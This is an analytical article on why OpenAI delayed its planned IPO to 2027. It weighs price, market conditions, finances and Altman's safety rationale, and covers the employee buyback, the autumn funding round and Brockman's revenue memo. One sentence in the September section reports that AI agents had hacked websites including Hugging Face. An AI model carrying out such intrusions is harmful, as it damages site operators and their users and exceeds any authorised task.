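Altman told employees that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He said several factors could speed up or delay the listing, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI IPO*. A year from then would end in June 2027, so his timeline included both September 2026 and the following spring.

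The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI's advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner for less, and that he told them any cut in the valuation target was a nonstarter, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI might list as late as 2027, possibly after Anthropic, and CNBC reported that OpenAI had not set a date, Dina wrote.

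Three news organizations published similar reports, so there was good evidence that OpenAI was considering a delay. The account of Altman's refusal is less certain, because it seems to come only from the Times's sources. Summaries of the article also differ on what the advisers wanted. Quartz described a choice, while The Decoder wrote that the advisers recommended the delay. If The Decoder is right, Altman's insistence on a trillion dollars was not the only reason to wait.

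Some later reports made the delay sound more settled than it was. Outlook Money wrote that three people had "confirmed" it, although the Times had reported only that OpenAI was leaning toward it. After the Times report, traders on Kalshi still put the chance of a listing before 1 January at 33%, and the chance of an official IPO announcement at 59% by 1 March 2027 and 73% by June.

Friar had already given associates 2027 as the listing year in October 2025, and Rolfes had called mid- to late 2027 realistic in April. After aiming for earlier dates, OpenAI was returning roughly to Friar's original timeline.

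### August: "in 2027", or sooner

Friar told an all-hands meeting on Wednesday 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". CNBC got the timing comment from two people familiar with her remarks, and OpenAI had not published them, so Dina's description of the timing as "on the record" isn't quite right.

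Friar said the listing could come sooner if the business kept growing fast. On 8 September she told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualized revenue had risen 20% between June and July, and business revenue 32%, according to Estrada. Three days later Altman still ruled out listing in 2026, so by September, at least, slow growth can't have been the whole reason for the delay.

### September: "not 2026"

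In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman became the first person at OpenAI to rule out a 2026 listing on the record. He said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". He said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology".

A September listing was already out of reach by then. OpenAI had not published an S-1, and even at SpaceX's pace of 23 days from publication to trading, its shares could not have started trading before 5 October. Altman was therefore ruling out a listing in the last three months of the year.

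Fortune published the interview on Saturday, at the end of an alarming week. AI agents had hacked websites including Hugging Face, where developers share models. On Tuesday Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic, Ma reported.

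Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. He also suggested to Fortune that the leading companies might soon announce a pact to slow development.

### Price, markets and finances

The reasons reported in June for the delay are hard to separate. Altman reportedly refused a price below $1 trillion, and market conditions and OpenAI's finances were probably why investors would not have paid that much.

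The Times's sources blamed volatile technology shares and SpaceX's performance after its IPO. By 25 June, SpaceX's shares had fallen from their peak but were still about 13% above the IPO price. Markets were still unsettled in September, after the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts. But in November, Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range on a bad day for technology companies. OpenAI's advisers could not have known this in June, but it suggests the market alone would not have stopped a strong company from listing.

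There is better evidence that OpenAI's finances were a problem. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* cited its growing losses as well as worries about the stock market, and The Decoder added that ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled. The timing made this worse, because the newest quarter in the prospectus for a September IPO would have been April to June, when OpenAI's growth slowed and its losses rose faster than its revenue. The Times published its report five days before that quarter ended, so OpenAI's managers must have had a fair idea of the results. Anthropic's results for the same quarter were much better.

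By waiting until 2027, OpenAI could first present a better quarter and better user numbers. By December it had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million subscribers, about twice as many subscribers as in March, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026).

By September, price was a weaker explanation for the delay than it had been in June. Private investors were now offering to invest at a $1.2 trillion valuation, more than the target Altman had reportedly refused to lower, but he still ruled out a 2026 listing. He may have raised his target, since OpenAI was asking those investors for a $1.5 trillion valuation, or he may have doubted that public investors would pay as much as private ones.

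Brian White, a banker at Piper Sandler, told Morningstar that the market was expecting the IPO, "so it's not a matter of if—just when". He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to list before other software companies could. White's firm advises companies on share sales, so he has an interest in both listings going ahead, but most of OpenAI's later statements fit his prediction that the company would go public.

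### Was safety the real reason?

The delay was already months old when Altman gave safety as the reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counted three explanations for the same date: valuation, readiness and safety. She wrote that the safety explanation could still be true, but that anyone reporting the delay as a new decision had "the sequence wrong". She mistakenly placed Friar's staff meeting before the June reports, when it took place in August. Her main point still holds, because events in September cannot have caused a change of plan reported in June.

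Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears "deeply valid" but wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than present concerns. The headline's claim that markets "aren't the culprit" goes too far, because Altman's silence about markets doesn't refute what the Times's sources had said about them.

Altman also had a legal reason not to mention price. Telling an interviewer that he was waiting for a trillion-dollar valuation might have broken the rules on promoting shares before a public filing. Safety was a much easier reason to give in public, so its omission from the June reports is more significant than the omission of price from the September interview.

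Estrada accepted the explanation and wrote that safety concerns were contributing to the delay. There is a reasonable case for that view. OpenAI had said on 8 June, before the summer's alarms, that some things it wanted to do would be easier as a private company, and Altman had talked since 2023 about decisions that shareholders might dislike. He told Fortune that OpenAI had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure", in which a nonprofit controls the business, because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying of the safety work, "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company".

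The possible pact strengthens his argument, though he did not make this point himself. If OpenAI had sold $60 billion of shares in October and agreed with its rivals in November to stop training larger models for six months, the new shareholders would have asked why the prospectus had not warned them. Warning them would have required OpenAI to reveal talks that Altman told Fortune he did not want to "pre-announce". A company has good reason to delay selling shares while it is in confidential talks that could change its revenue.

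OpenAI's behavior that week was mixed evidence at best. Friar described the company's growth to investors on the day Coxon resigned, and two days later OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks, built on its new GPT-6 Astra model. This doesn't contradict Altman, because a company can sell its current models while slowing work on the next ones. But he named no test that would show when safety had improved enough for OpenAI to list, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 2027 listing would mean that the safety work had succeeded or only that the price had improved.

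Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman's announcement left it up to Amodei to respond, since he had just called for a slowdown while preparing Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO less than ten weeks later. Its managers evidently thought a company could worry about the pace of AI and still sell shares, so safety concerns did not make a delay necessary.

The explanations are reasonably consistent if they apply to different months. Concern about price, driven by weak accounts and a nervous market, is the best-supported reason for the decision in June to delay the listing to 2027. Safety is a plausible reason for not reversing that decision in September, when growth had recovered and private investors were offering a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. The safety alarm also hurt the market. AI shares fell around the world on the Monday after the interview, so listing then would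 have been unwise even for a company that cared only about its price.

### Cash for employees without an IPO

By 11 August OpenAI had already eased one pressure to list by buying back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that the company bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been among the buyers in earlier tender offers, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

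| Tender offer | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | – |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| By August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

Employees of a company that stays private for a long time can owe tax on shares they cannot sell. Javier Avalos, chief executive of the data firm Caplight, said many OpenAI employees had fully owned their shares for some time, and that companies at that stage face pressure to let staff sell. The buyback gave employees cash sooner than a September IPO would have, because the usual lock-up would have stopped them from selling right after the listing.

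OpenAI had been preparing the sale since its March fundraising, well before the reports of a delay. The sale is therefore not evidence that the company had already decided to wait, although it made waiting easier.

The employees who sold gave up a lot of money on paper, since their shares would have been worth about $10.3 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI got from private investors in November. OpenAI benefited because it bought shares in the summer and sold new ones in the autumn at a price almost 50% higher. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had wanted to buy, possibly because some employees expected a better price after the IPO.

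A buyback doesn't help a company meet its capital needs. OpenAI spent $7 billion of its own cash on this one, almost twice what it had burned in the first quarter.

### The autumn funding round

OpenAI went back to private investors to raise more money without listing. By early November it was reportedly seeking around $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, and SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were among those in talks. Kitson reported on 5 November that OpenAI wanted to finish the fundraising before Anthropic listed and to have cash in reserve in case its own 2027 listing slipped.

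The terms changed almost immediately. By 6 November, OpenAI had received a first payment of about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected up to $20 billion in total over the following weeks, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) relied on one person for the figures, so the terms are less certain than those of the spring round, which OpenAI announced itself.

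| | Sought in September and October | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Valuation | At least $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Received | – | About $11 billion, or $15 billion |

The two figures in the last cell come from different reports. CNBC put the total at $15 billion on 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but Faisal still reported about $11 billion in early December. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

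EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the round had still not closed on 1 December and that OpenAI had cut both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected. 金融界 blamed a sharp fall in AI shares and worries about how much AI companies were spending. The two explanations probably describe the same thing. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) concluded that OpenAI got its money, but not on the terms it wanted. The first payment arrived 13 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so OpenAI met part of its deadline.

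### How long OpenAI can afford to wait

The spring fundraising did far more than the autumn round to make the delay possible. According to *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026), OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion and was on track to burn $45 billion that year, up from the $25 billion it had planned in February. Without the $122 billion it raised in the spring, it would have run out of cash before the end of the year.

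The table gives a rough estimate of how much cash OpenAI will have if it does not list in 2027. The estimate assumes that every spring investor pays in full by the end of 2026, that the buyback is not part of the reported cash burn, and that OpenAI raises no more money.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the start of 2026 | $40 billion |
| Spring round | +$122 billion |
| First payment of the autumn round | +$11 billion |
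| Cash burn in 2026 | −$45 billion |
| Employee buyback | −$7 billion |
| Left at the end of 2026 | $121 billion |
| Cash burn in 2027, as forecast in July | −$63 billion |
| Left at the end of 2027 | $58 billion |

On these figures, OpenAI could get through 2027 without an IPO. The autumn round alone would cover only about two months of the burn forecast for 2027, or nearly four if it reaches $20 billion. But if OpenAI overshoots its 2027 forecast by 80% as well, it will burn about $113 billion and end the year with about $8 billion. Delaying the IPO another year would then be very hard without a new source of money.

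### What OpenAI said in November and December

At the Wall Street Journal's conference on 4 November, Brockman said he believed OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027, and said yes when asked whether it could go public that year. This was weaker than Friar's statement in August, since a company can be ready to list and choose not to. On 1 December EconoTimes gave a narrower window, the first half of 2027, without giving a source. If OpenAI took as long as SpaceX did to go from publishing its S-1 to trading, it would have to publish by about 7 June to start trading by 30 June.

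In a memo on 3 December, Brockman told employees to prepare for life as a public company. He wrote that they should welcome the kinds of pressure that go with good business discipline and resist any that "get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). "Time-discounted revenue", which discounts future sales as investors discount future profits, would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success.

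If OpenAI discounts future revenue by 20% a year, a project expected to bring in $100 million one year from now is worth $83 million today, and one expected to bring in $130 million three years from now is worth $75 million. Staff should therefore choose the first, even though it brings in less. Brockman also wrote that most projects should aim for results within a period such as six months, because two years is an extremely long time in AI. He made exceptions for some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs.

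Critics of a listing worry about this kind of pressure, which appeared before OpenAI had sold any shares to the public. It also fits poorly with the reason Altman gave in September. If staying private was meant to let OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue, a memo asking staff to weigh each project's effect on revenue suggests that this was already getting harder. Still, Brockman's line about the mission allows for safety work, and a company can set sales targets for its products without applying them to its safety researchers.

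Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, linked the memo to reports that sales growth had stalled. On the day Brockman sent it, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. The Journal blamed a lukewarm reception for the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI replied that its annualized business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was expanding quickly. The third-quarter figure does not answer the report, which was about October and November.

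The flat revenue weakens the case for waiting. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by about two-thirds between the end of June and the end of November, but all of that growth came before October. The growth made a trillion-dollar price much easier to defend. If December is flat too, revenue for 2026 will be about $34.9 billion, slightly less than the $36 billion OpenAI forecast in July. The 2027 prospectus would then show a strong third quarter followed by a quarter in which growth had nearly stopped.

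Brockman spoke about the date again on 8 December, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco. He said OpenAI would go public when it decided the time was right, but that 2027 was "kind of the area that we think is most likely". Asked how the company would win investors' confidence, he called OpenAI "a very simple business" that buys, rents or builds computing power and resells it "at a positive margin". He did not address the cash burn, and the margin he described excludes most of OpenAI's research spending.

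Fortune's editor, Alyson Shontell, also asked Brockman whether OpenAI might have a new chief executive by the time it listed. That morning, the Financial Times had called him OpenAI's "leader in waiting" and reported that he now oversaw more than half of the company. Brockman neither confirmed nor ruled out a change, and talked instead about how closely he and Altman work together.
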